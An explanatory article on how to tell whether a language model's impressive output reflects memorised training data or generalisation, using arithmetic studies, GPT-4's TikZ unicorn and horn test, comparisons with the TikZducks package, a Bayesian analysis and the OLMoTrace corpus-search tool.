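# Telling generalised reasoning from memorised training examples in impressive AI outputs

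## What memorisation and generalisation mean in a language model

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of a text is and writes by choosing likely pieces one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Some of their outputs seem to require understanding. For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, drew a recognisable unicorn by writing code for a diagram. How much such an output shows about the model depends on what its training data contained. Researchers call it memorisation when a model reproduces material from its training, and generalisation when it uses something learned from other cases to do a task correctly on cases that its training did not contain. The output alone seldom shows which happened, since a correct sum looks the same whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

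### Training on the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt p, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the probability of a whole continuation y as a product over its tokens:

$$q(y \mid p) = q(y_1 \mid p) \times q(y_2 \mid p, y_1) \times \dots \times q(y_\ell \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

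If a model gives each token in a continuation a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole continuation is about 0.35 for ten tokens and about 0.005 for fifty. Long exact matches are therefore rare unless the model gives every token a probability very close to 1.

Training sets these probabilities. The developer starts with a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers, and feeds it passages from the training corpus, which is all the text, including code, that the model learns from. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Corpora are large. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), for example, studies GPT-Neo models trained on The Pile, which contains 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and source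 code.

Every training corpus also ends at some date, called the cutoff. The corpus of the open model OLMo 2 ends in December 2023, so Cooper and colleagues could use Wikipedia entries from 2024 as text that the model had no chance to memorise. Text published after a cutoff can still include some older text in quotations. For example, the novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* appeared after the cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, but it repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

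This procedure can produce both rules and copies, and nothing in it favours rules, because both make the next token more probable. Weights that encode a software licence word by word predict it well, which helps if the corpus repeats that licence thousands of times. If the corpus holds many different sums, weights that encode how to add predict those sums and others that never occurred in it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found many licences and other boilerplate among the passages that a small OLMo 2 model could complete word for word. A model without a search tool can produce such passages only if they are in its weights, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues.

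Memorised passages and general rules share a language model's weight matrices but rely on different parts of them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split matrices of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model into components and ranked these by how sharply the model's average error changes when they are altered. Components that many different texts use rank higher than those that only a few passages use. After the researchers removed low-ranking components from three layers, the model kept only 3 to 16 per cent of its score at reciting memorised passages, but 95 to 106 per cent on logical reasoning and 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model set out exactly the same working as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model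 had memorised sums or whether exact calculation depends on components with a narrow use.

### One sum, from recall to extrapolation

A language model can answer a question by verbatim recall, which means producing a passage that appears word for word, or nearly so, in its training data. The sum 12345678 + 87654321 = 99999999 probably appears on many web pages, so a model could have stored it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, gave this sum to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and it answered correctly. When they dropped the last digit of the second number, making the sum 12345678 + 8765432, GPT-3 answered 99999999 again instead of 21111110. They guessed that it had remembered the first sum and could not calculate with numbers that long. One example cannot prove this, but it is the kind of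 error we would expect from a model relying on recall.

If one digit changes and the prompt asks for 12345678 + 87654320, the corpus may not contain that sum, but it does contain a near neighbour, a training example that resembles the requested output without being identical to it. Lowering the last digit of the stored answer, 99999999, gives 99999998, which is correct. This is adaptation, which means making small changes to one or a few near neighbours. It fails easily. The answer to 12345678 + 87654322 is 100000000, because a carry runs through all eight columns, and changing the last digit of 99999999 cannot produce that. With prose, adaptation can draw on several neighbours at once. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from partly overlapping sequences in its corpus.

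A model could instead have learned to add by carrying. It adds the digits in the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of the result, carries any 1 to the next column and repeats. The procedure uses a hundred one-digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, which the model may well have memorised, but the corpus never contained the combination of them needed for this pair of numbers. Much generalisation similarly combines recalled parts in new ways.

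Language models cannot have memorised every sum they get right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. Small models trained only on arithmetic provide clearer evidence. There are 10 billion possible five-digit additions, and a training run in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covered at most 4 million examples. The learned procedure can still fail on types of sum that are rare in the training data. The initial model failed on sums in which a carry runs through several columns in a row, which are rare among random numbers, so the researchers made them more frequent in the training data.

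The last step is extrapolation, which is generalisation to cases that differ in kind from those in the corpus rather than lying between them. For addition, that means numbers longer than any the model trained on. Wang and colleagues trained BART, an older language model, on sums in which all the numbers had three digits. About 1,600 examples were enough for 99 per cent accuracy on unseen three-digit sums. But a version with a perfect score on such sums failed to extrapolate. It got 15 of 1,500 right when at least one of the numbers to be added had two digits, and none of 1,500 when the answer had four.

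Part of such a failure may come from the layout of the question, which also changes when the numbers get longer, rather than from the arithmetic. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) therefore treats small numbers padded to three digits, real three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, and real three-digit sums with one as separate cases. A model may also have several procedures for addition where a person has one. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) concludes that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, does not use a single general method to add numbers of different lengths. All these models are small or old, so their failures illustrate the categories better than they predict what the largest models of 2026 will do.

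### Two definitions of memorisation

Measuring memorisation requires a stricter definition than the everyday one. Carlini and colleagues call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training corpus contains s directly after some k-token prompt p, and the model produces s when it is given p and always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In their main tests, s was 50 tokens long, or about 25 English words.

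Cooper and colleagues have tightened the definition of memorisation because a good model will complete some passages correctly without having stored them. They require the model to give a passage a higher probability than it gives comparable text from outside the corpus, and to produce the passage within a realistic number of attempts. The limit on attempts matters because a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can count as memorised and still need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts before it is likely to appear. By their measure, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

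Counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced, is about cause. It measures how much better a model does on an example x when x was in its training data than when it was left out:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin S}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here S is a random subset of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the model's score on x, such as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. 𝔼 is an average over many subsets and training runs.

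To illustrate the calculation with an invented example, let x be the line "48213 + 7768 = 55981", and let M be the share of the five answer digits that a model gets right. A researcher trains eight models that are too weak to learn addition, four with x in the data and four without it. She repeats this with eight models that learn to carry.

| | Digits right, trained with x | Average | Digits right, trained without x | Average | mem(x) |
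|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that cannot add | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 0.95 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Models that can add | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the models trained on x give its true continuation, so Carlini's definition would count the answer as extractable in both rows. The difference shows only when these models are compared with models that never saw x. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on real text, with 400 models for each dataset. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, while templated notices about stock options, which had many near copies in the corpus, scored about 0.04.

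A low counterfactual score does not prove that the model learned a rule, however. If a famous quotation appears in a thousand documents, removing one of them changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the words from the other 999. The score is therefore close to zero even though the model has copied the text. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Extractability, by contrast, increases with repetition. Carlini and colleagues found that the more often a string occurs in the corpus, the more likely a model is to reproduce it.

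A model can both memorise and generalise. One that has learned to multiply may also have stored the value of 2¹⁰⁰ digit by digit, and nothing in training deletes the stored value once the model has learned the rule. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why a correct answer does not reveal whether the model calculated it or recalled it.

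A model can also reproduce a common phrase without having copied it from any one document. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model is likely to continue with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. By the paper's test, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorised could be merely common text.

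Researchers disagree about how far this goes. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted memorised passages from a corpus and retrained, and the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of them. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of the deleted passages remained in the corpus, and that a near-duplicate should count as the same text. Cooper and colleagues' reading seems better for judging ability, because Liu and colleagues themselves traced these completions to similar texts and to simple patterns such as counting, and found nothing they would call creative.

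### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured storage by training small models on random strings, which have no rule to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits are needed to encode it using the model. The total number of bits saved across the dataset is the amount the model has stored. As the datasets grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

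Other estimates are lower. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for a similar experiment with random labels. The number depends on the material and the type of network, but in all these studies capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in two thousand. This estimate assumes that the bits-per-parameter figure, which comes from models of at most 20 million parameters, holds for a model four hundred times the size. It also ignores how well text compresses, but even at ten to one the model could hold only half a per cent of its training text. Most of what it learns from the rest must therefore be patterns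 that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, and only then began to improve on passages from outside the training set.

This argument is strong for whole families of tasks but weak for single outputs. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, and each sum takes about 27 bits to store. A model would need around 6 × 10¹⁶ parameters to store them all, so one that reliably adds randomly chosen eight-digit numbers must be calculating. But 3.6 gigabytes can also hold several thousand novels, and the code for a drawing of a unicorn is much shorter than a novel, so capacity alone cannot show that a model did not store one particular drawing. Averages also help little with popular material, because Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, whereas an ordinary corpus may contain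 many copies of a bestseller.

### What recall and calculation predict

People who test a model usually want to know how it will do on the next question. A model can only give the date of a treaty by recalling it, so recall is not a defect in itself. But success by recall predicts further success only where the training corpus already contains the answer or something close to it. If two models both answer a hundred well-known sums correctly, one by recalling stored answers and the other by carrying digits, they get the same score, but the first will fail on almost all of a hundred random eight-digit sums. Success by a general procedure predicts success on questions further from the corpus, up to the procedure's limit, which for BART was three digits.

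The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that early models' accuracy at arithmetic closely followed how often the numbers in the question occur in ordinary text. One would expect this pattern if the models relied partly on recalling their training data, but it could also arise if they had learned a procedure and practised it more on common numbers.

A model's response to small changes in a prompt can also suggest whether it is relying on memorisation. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, show that as they corrupted the text, GPT-4o's ability to continue a Shakespeare poem dropped abruptly, while its performance on a BBC article published too recently to be in its training data declined gradually. They caution that a sharp drop can also mean that the model never learned enough about the altered problem to solve it.

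## GPT-4's drawings of animals in TikZ

In September 2022, six months before GPT-4's release, researchers at Microsoft saw a demonstration of the model, and some of them soon got access after promising to keep it secret. One of them, the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck, had it draw a unicorn in TikZ. The drawing is a good case for examining what an impressive output shows, because it is simple enough to compare with animals that people had already drawn in TikZ. Bubeck and his colleagues told the story in 2023 to David Kestenbaum, a radio journalist who had studied physics, for This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*.

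### The unicorn and its missing horn

The researchers knew that they could mistake recall for reasoning, so they made up questions they did not expect to be on the internet. Bubeck asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. The older ChatGPT proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and added the laptop, bottle and nail in that order.

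One night Bubeck wondered whether GPT-4 could draw. His version could only read and write text, so he asked for a picture in the form of code. He chose the language TikZ because he thought it was obscure. TikZ is used to draw pictures in LaTeX, the typesetting system in which many scientists write their papers. A TikZ program lists shapes and their coordinates, which LaTeX turns into an image. When Bubeck ran GPT-4's code, he got a unicorn with an oval body, four rectangles for legs, little squares for hooves, an oval head, a mane, and a tiny yellow triangle for a horn.

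His colleague Ece Kamar did not believe that GPT-4 had worked this out. She was sure that "there's just a pink unicorn somewhere that it's memorizing". To test this, the researchers deleted the horn from the code and turned the animal to face the other way. Then they opened a new session, pasted in the edited code, explained that it drew a unicorn with no horn, and asked GPT-4 to add one. GPT-4 put the horn on the head.

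### What each step of the horn test rules out

A few lines of invented code show why the researchers made these edits. They draw a body, a head and a horn in roughly the way Kestenbaum describes:

```latex
\fill[pink] (0,0) ellipse (1.5 and 0.8);
\fill[pink] (2,1.2) ellipse (0.5 and 0.4);
\fill[yellow] (1.9,1.55) -- (2.1,1.55) -- (2,2.1) -- cycle;
```

The head is an oval centred 2 units to the right of the body's centre and 1.2 units above it. The horn is a triangle whose tip is directly above the head, at (2, 2.1).

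Deleting the last line removes the answer from the prompt, so GPT-4 cannot simply repeat it. The new session serves the same purpose, because a chatbot works from the whole conversation so far and could have copied the original horn from the old session.

Mirroring the drawing tests whether the model is recalling the code from its weights. Every horizontal coordinate changes sign, so the head moves to (−2, 1.2) and the tip of a correct horn moves to (−2, 2.1). Even if the training corpus contained this exact unicorn, a model that completed the file from memory would write the original triangle, and the horn would hang in the air behind the animal's tail. To put the horn on the head, a model has to calculate the horn's position from the head's position in the edited code.

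This reasoning holds only if the researchers changed the individual coordinates. TikZ can mirror a whole picture with a single instruction at the top of the file, and the old horn coordinates would then put the horn on the head without any calculation. Kamar recalled that they could "translate the whole thing 180 degrees or whatever", which doesn't show which method they used.

The difficulty of the task also depends on whether the code contained comments labelling the parts of the drawing, which programmers often write. Without them, GPT-4 had to infer from size and position which of two ovals was the head, rather than just find the word "head" and place a triangle above the shape beside it. Kamar mentions that they could "strip down all of the code", which may mean that they removed such comments.

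A model could also pass the horn test by always putting a new triangle on top of the highest shape. The head of a standing animal is usually its highest part, so this rule would work for this unicorn but fail for one that is grazing. The rule would still count as generalisation, because it works for coordinates that the corpus does not contain, but following it takes much less than recognising a head. A single success cannot show which of the two the model did. If the researchers really changed the coordinates, the test makes it unlikely that the model recalled a finished unicorn verbatim. It is weaker evidence against the model having adapted a similar drawing.

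### Animals in TikZ before GPT-4

Using TikZ did less to rule out recall than Bubeck hoped. TikZ is made for drawing pictures, although Kestenbaum describes it as a language not really meant for that. Its users have long drawn animals for fun, and Packt's *Drawing cute creatures*, a section of a TikZ handbook, treats drawing rubber ducks and favourite animals as an established habit of the community.

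The known drawings most like the unicorn are by a LaTeX programmer who goes by the name samcarter. *The TikZducks package* (samcarter, 2019) is the April 2019 manual for version 1.1 of a package that draws rubber ducks. The package began as an answer to "How can we draw a duck?" on TeX Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for LaTeX users. The two main LaTeX distributions include it, and its code is also public on GitHub, so there are many copies online. The manual shows dozens of ducks, each beside the code that produces it. They include a "Unicorn duck" with a pink body, a horn and long purplish hair, and a brown "Horse duck" with a mane and a tail.

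The same programmer also made TikZlings, a package of other animals. An announcement from CTAN (2018), the main archive of LaTeX software, lists ten creatures in the first release of November 2018, including a bear, a penguin and a sloth. *The TikZlings package* (samcarter, 2022) documents 23 animals and a snowman in version 1.0, as of June 2022. None of them is a horse or a unicorn, and the closest is a rhinoceros. The accessories include fourteen kinds of headgear, such as a beret and alien antennae, but no unicorn horn.

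There is also a large supply of TikZ code of every kind outside these packages. In *AutomaTikZ*, Belouadi, Lauscher and Eger (2024) built DaTikZ, a dataset for training models to turn captions into scientific figures. It pairs 119,789 TikZ drawings from November 2006 to June 2023 with captions. They left out about 120,000 more drawings from scientific papers because the extracted code would not run. They also note that nearly 10 per cent of the questions on TeX Stack Exchange concern TikZ, which makes it the site's most discussed topic.

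Greisinger and Eger (2026), in *TikZilla*, built a far larger version of the dataset, with about two million distinct drawings, by adding newer papers and some 5,500 repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also recounted the first version and got a slightly lower total than originally reported, because each drawing in its synthetic part had appeared with two different captions.

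| Source of the drawings | First DaTikZ | DaTikZ-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers on arXiv | 85,656 | 1,471,083 |
| GitHub | 0 | 413,178 |
| TeX Stack Exchange | 29,238 | 97,909 |
| Websites that collect good examples | 981 | 5,196 |
| Synthetic | 1,957 | 13,514 |
| Total | 117,832 | 2,000,880 |

These totals show how much TikZ a company can collect from the web, but they are a poor guide to how many of the drawings show animals. Most are diagrams, charts and similar figures from scientific papers. When Belouadi and colleagues wanted their models to draw everyday objects, they asked GPT-4 to make examples from lists of object categories and emoji descriptions. All the synthetic drawings in the first version were made this way. That suggests, though it does not prove, that drawings of such objects with usable captions were scarce. Many drawings in the 2026 version are also too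 recent to have influenced GPT-4.

A model could learn TikZ's commands, how coordinates work and how to build a figure from simple shapes from plenty of existing material. There were also some drawings that looked like a unicorn, though far fewer.

### How the ducks compare with GPT-4's unicorn

A user of TikZducks does not draw the unicorn duck shape by shape. One command produces it:

```latex
\duck[body=pink, unicorn=magenta!60!violet, longhair=magenta!60!violet]
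```

The shapes themselves are in the package's source file, so a model that reproduced the manual would write this command and get a duck with a horn. GPT-4 instead specified ovals, rectangles and a triangle, and the result had four legs, so it did not reproduce the manual.

The source file is a closer match in kind. In the manual, samcarter explains that the ducks consist mostly of basic geometric shapes, but that more complex parts, such as the hairstyles, were first drawn in a graphics program that converts drawings to TikZ paths. In the 2025 source code of *The tikzducks package*, samcarter (2025) builds the head from an ellipse centred at (0.90, 1.50). The unicorn's horn is a triangle in the horn's colour with a slightly smaller one in the body's colour on top, which leaves a coloured outline. The code tilts both triangles by 25 degrees, which puts their tips near (0.65, 2.40), above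 the top of the head at y = 2.125. The 2019 file may differ in details.

| Part | GPT-4's unicorn | Unicorn duck |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Oval | Curved path |
| Head | Oval | Ellipse |
| Horn | One small yellow triangle | Two stacked triangles, tilted, with a purplish outline |
| Mane | Yes | Long hair |
| Legs | Four rectangles with squares for hooves | None |
| Bill | None | Yes |

The pink body is the most striking feature the two drawings share, but it is weak evidence of copying. Pink is a common colour for unicorns in toys and children's books, and the model could just as well have picked it up from text about those. The yellow horn and the hooves have no counterpart in the duck. To turn one drawing into the other, a model would have to remove the bill, add four legs at plausible distances, simplify the body and replace nearly all the coordinates. So little of the duck would remain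 that it would not be fair to call the result an adaptation.

But a model could have learned pieces of the method from these files. The duck manual names four points on the duck, including the head, where users can attach more accessories. A model that read enough code of this kind might learn that accessories go at the top of the head. Learning this takes more than copying numbers, because the animals in TikZlings differ so much in shape that, as samcarter admits, it is very difficult to make accessories that fit them all. To fit a top hat on an owl, the manual enlarges the hat and shifts it down and to the left. A horn positioned for the duck would likewise miss the head of GPT-4's unicorn unless the model moved it.

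### What OpenAI disclosed about the corpus

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4 trained on any of these files. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the training data only as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from others. It gives no further details of how the company built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

*Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, reports OpenAI's disclosure that most of GPT-4's training data came from before September 2021, with traces of later material. The 2019 duck manual and the first ten TikZlings are well before that date. The TikZlings manual dates from June 2022, so GPT-4 could have seen it only if it was among the later material. Other companies did train on this type of code. According to Belouadi and colleagues, the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model included the LaTeX source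 files of arXiv papers.

GPT-4's corpus therefore plausibly contained TikZducks, and very plausibly contained a lot of other TikZ code. Even if it did contain TikZducks, that would not show that GPT-4 copied them. Belouadi and colleagues later measured copying in TikZ models, including GPT-4, and found little sign of it.

### How near neighbours change the weight of the drawing

Near neighbours can weaken the evidence from a drawing even if nobody proves that the model used them. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let C be the hypothesis that GPT-4 has the ability to compose, meaning that it can put together a drawing from parts it learned separately, such as what unicorns look like, how coordinates work and which commands TikZ has. Let D be the observation that it produced a recognisable unicorn. Then

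$$P(C \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(D \mid C)\,P(C) + P(D \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}$$

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that an observer starts by giving C a probability of 0.2, and thinks that a model with the ability would produce the drawing with a chance of 0.8. If the corpus contained nothing like a TikZ unicorn, a model without the ability could succeed only by a lucky accident, with a chance of perhaps 0.02. The drawing then makes a large difference:

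$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.176} \approx 0.91$$

Now suppose that the corpus did contain near neighbours, and that they raise the chance of success without the ability to 0.4:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.48} \approx 0.33$$

In the first case, a model that can compose is 40 times as likely to produce the drawing as one that cannot. In the second case, it is only twice as likely to produce the same drawing.

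The horn test adds separate evidence. Suppose GPT-4 is four times as likely to place the horn correctly if it can compose as it is if it can't. A correct placement then multiplies the odds that it can compose by four, from 1:2 (a probability of 0.33) to 2:1 (0.67).

This multiplication is valid only if the two observations are independent given each hypothesis. That is, once we know whether GPT-4 can compose, its success with the drawing must not change how likely it is to succeed with the horn. This assumption is probably too generous, because a model that had stored many TikZ animals with labelled heads would do better at both tasks without any ability to compose. If this overlap means that the horn test favours composition by a factor of only 1.5, the probability that GPT-4 can compose rises from 0.33 to 0.43 instead of 0.67.

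In practice, an observer does not know whether the corpus contained useful near neighbours. She can assign a probability n that it did and average over the two cases, which makes the chance of the drawing without composition 0.4n + 0.02(1 − n). The other numbers, including the factor of four for the horn test, do not change.

| Probability that the corpus held useful near neighbours | Chance of the drawing without composition | Probability of composition after the drawing | After the horn test |
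|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even a one-in-ten suspicion that the corpus contains near neighbours lowers the result from 0.91 to 0.78, because near neighbours make it much easier to succeed without the ability. Two observers who disagree completely about the corpus reach 0.91 and 0.33 after the drawing. The horn test brings them closer, to 0.98 and 0.67.

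The calculation simplifies in two other ways. It treats composition as an ability a model either has or lacks, but a model could be good at combining familiar animal parts and very bad at drawing a bicycle. It also assumes that listeners would have heard about a failure. Bubeck's unicorn seems to have been his first attempt, but the group tried many odd tasks over several weeks. If someone tries ten tasks and a model has a 2 per cent chance of passing each by luck, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one success to report.

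### Whether anyone can test a model with a secret corpus

Bubeck told This American Life that the drawing showed him "another type of intelligence", and he agreed that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn was. The 14 researchers who experimented with the model at Microsoft concluded in a paper that it showed sparks of artificial general intelligence, meaning the ability to do all kinds of intellectual work.

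One of them, the mathematician Ronen Eldan, was sceptical at first and expected GPT-4 to be good only at finding the right words. He gave the example of his wife, a psychologist, who once heard a mathematics professor in Tel Aviv describe his current research. She replied that he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She was exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought language models did the same on a larger scale. He changed his mind after long conversations with GPT-4 about advanced mathematics, which gave it many more chances to go wrong than a single remark would.

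Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was impressed but would not say that GPT-4 truly understood. Several outside researchers told Kestenbaum that proving that it was intelligent would take many experiments that nobody had yet done. Kestenbaum also reports that GPT-4 was terrible at tic-tac-toe. That game uses only nine positions on a grid, so placing one horn correctly is not good evidence that GPT-4 has a general grasp of two-dimensional space.

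Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who often criticises claims about AI, raised a more basic objection in "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?" (2023). He argued that nobody could seriously test the paper's central claim because scientists had no access to the training data. Readers had to take on faith that the tasks were new to the model, although there were already reports of test questions in the corpus. He also passed on a concern from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training corpus, so a task that was new when a researcher invented it might not be new to the next version.

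OpenAI reported that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. The training data also contained a minority of the problems in the exams OpenAI used to test GPT-4. OpenAI could remove those problems and recalculate the scores because it had the data, but Kamar had no way to search it for her pink unicorn.

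Contrary to Marcus's objection, some claims can be tested without access to the training corpus. If an experimenter takes a drawing of ten shapes and moves each to one of a hundred positions, there are 10²⁰ possible versions, and no corpus can contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that reliably puts the horn on the head in randomly chosen versions must be using the coordinates it is given. The horn test was a first step towards this kind of experiment, but its weakness is that the researchers describe only one trial.

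Researchers can also compare versions of a model with different training cutoffs. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models (2024)* did this with made-up-alphabet puzzles that critics had published as a challenge. One version of GPT-4 had a cutoff of April 2023, before the puzzles were published, and another had a cutoff of December 2023, after they were published. Both did poorly when they could not run code. When the later version could run code, it did well, and it did equally well on new puzzles that used an unpublished alphabet. Leaked answers would have helped the later version even without code, and would not have helped with the new alphabet.

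This reply answers the strongest version of Marcus's objection, that nothing about such a model is testable, but not everything he wrote. Fresh edits can show that a model is not reciting. Whether it is adapting or composing depends on how far its output is from the nearest thing in the corpus, which the edits don't measure. A model that handles 10²⁰ versions of one unicorn may have learned from a thousand other TikZ animals or from none. Marcus's complaint therefore still applies to the original drawing, for which anyone without the corpus can only guess at n in the table above.

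### What further drawings should look like

If recall, adaptation and composition are competing explanations, they should predict different results for other requests. Five follow-ups to Bubeck's request would help tell them apart.

| Request | Verbatim recall | Adaptation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same unicorn, many times over | Nearly the same code each time | One basic layout with changes of colour and size | Several layouts, most of them recognisable |
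| A penguin, which TikZlings includes, and a giraffe, which the 2022 version lacks | A good penguin and no usable giraffe | A good penguin, and a giraffe that looks like some other animal with a new colour | Similar quality, apart from differences in how hard the animals are to draw |
| A horn for an unlabelled animal whose shapes have all moved | A horn at the old coordinates | A horn on the head if the pose is a common one | A horn on the head even if the animal is grazing or lying down |
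| A unicorn with six legs and a horn on its knee | An ordinary unicorn | Extra parts in the wrong place or on top of others | Six legs with sensible spacing and a horn at the knee |
| The same unicorn in SVG, a common web format for pictures | Nothing usable unless the corpus has an SVG copy | Good only if there are similar SVG drawings | About as good as in TikZ |

The SVG request helps test whether a model has learned what the coordinates mean in each language. A larger vertical coordinate means higher up in TikZ but normally lower down in SVG, so a model that reuses its TikZ numbers unchanged will draw the unicorn upside down.

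No single row can settle the question, because either explanation can fit a good drawing or a bad one. A model that composes may still draw a bad giraffe because giraffes are hard, and one that adapts may draw a good giraffe because its training data contained one that nobody has thought to look for. The pattern across many requests is more informative. The programmer Simon Willison relies on this for his own test, which asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. If a company had trained its model on that one picture, the model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. Willison (2026) describes a comparison of seven current models that found no sign of this. Outputs alone also don't show how a model represents a head or a leg. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the network for features that correspond to parts of a drawing.

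Bubeck's exact request has become a poor test of newer models. The first DaTikZ contains nearly two thousand drawings by GPT-4, most or all of them of everyday objects and emoji. A programmer called brsolo has also published *Unicorn-Test*, a collection of unicorns that various open models drew when given the prompt "Draw a unicorn in TikZ". Training data from today's web can therefore include what Kamar suspected in 2022, a TikZ unicorn that matches the request word for word.

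## Searching the training data for the source of an output

The most direct way to learn whether a model copied an output is to search its training data for that output. People who cannot do so have to guess what is online, and they often guess wrong. This happens easily with ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. One user gave a GPT-4 model the top lines of words in large ASCII lettering and had it complete them. In one style, E and F look the same in the top four lines, but the model wrote "BREAKFAST" and not "BRFAFAST", as if it had recognised the English word. The user thought the model was unlikely to have memorised this word in this style.

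A critic replied that the lettering came from a free web tool more than 17 years old, whose output could well be in the training data. The user then searched the web for "breakfast" in ASCII art and found a drawing very similar to the model's. For the rarer word "PREFAB", GPT-4o wrote "PREE", so the user decided that it probably did not connect the drawings with English words. It had still learned the letters' shapes, since GPT-4 could also complete random strings of letters. The critic also remembered a website with thousands of ASCII drawings of animals and other things, far more than anyone could have made by hand, so even a picture that nobody would bother to draw may have copies online.

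### How OLMoTrace searches a corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that takes a response from one of these models and shows which parts of it appear word for word in the corpus. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the corpus has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

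1. **Index the corpus.** Before anyone asks a question, a program sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. In this sorted list, called a suffix array, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps, because each step halves the part of the list still to search.
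2. **Find the longest matches.** Starting from each token of the response, the tool looks up all the text from there to the end. That whole text is almost never in the corpus, but one of the two entries next to the place where it would belong shares the longest possible beginning with it. The tool keeps these shared beginnings, or spans, and drops any that lie inside a longer one. A span cannot run past a full stop or a line break.
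3. **Keep the rarest.** For each span, the tool multiplies together how frequent its tokens are in the corpus. Long spans and spans with unusual words get the lowest products. The tool keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the response, which makes 23 for a response of average length.
4. **Show the sources.** The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each span, merges overlapping spans, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the response.

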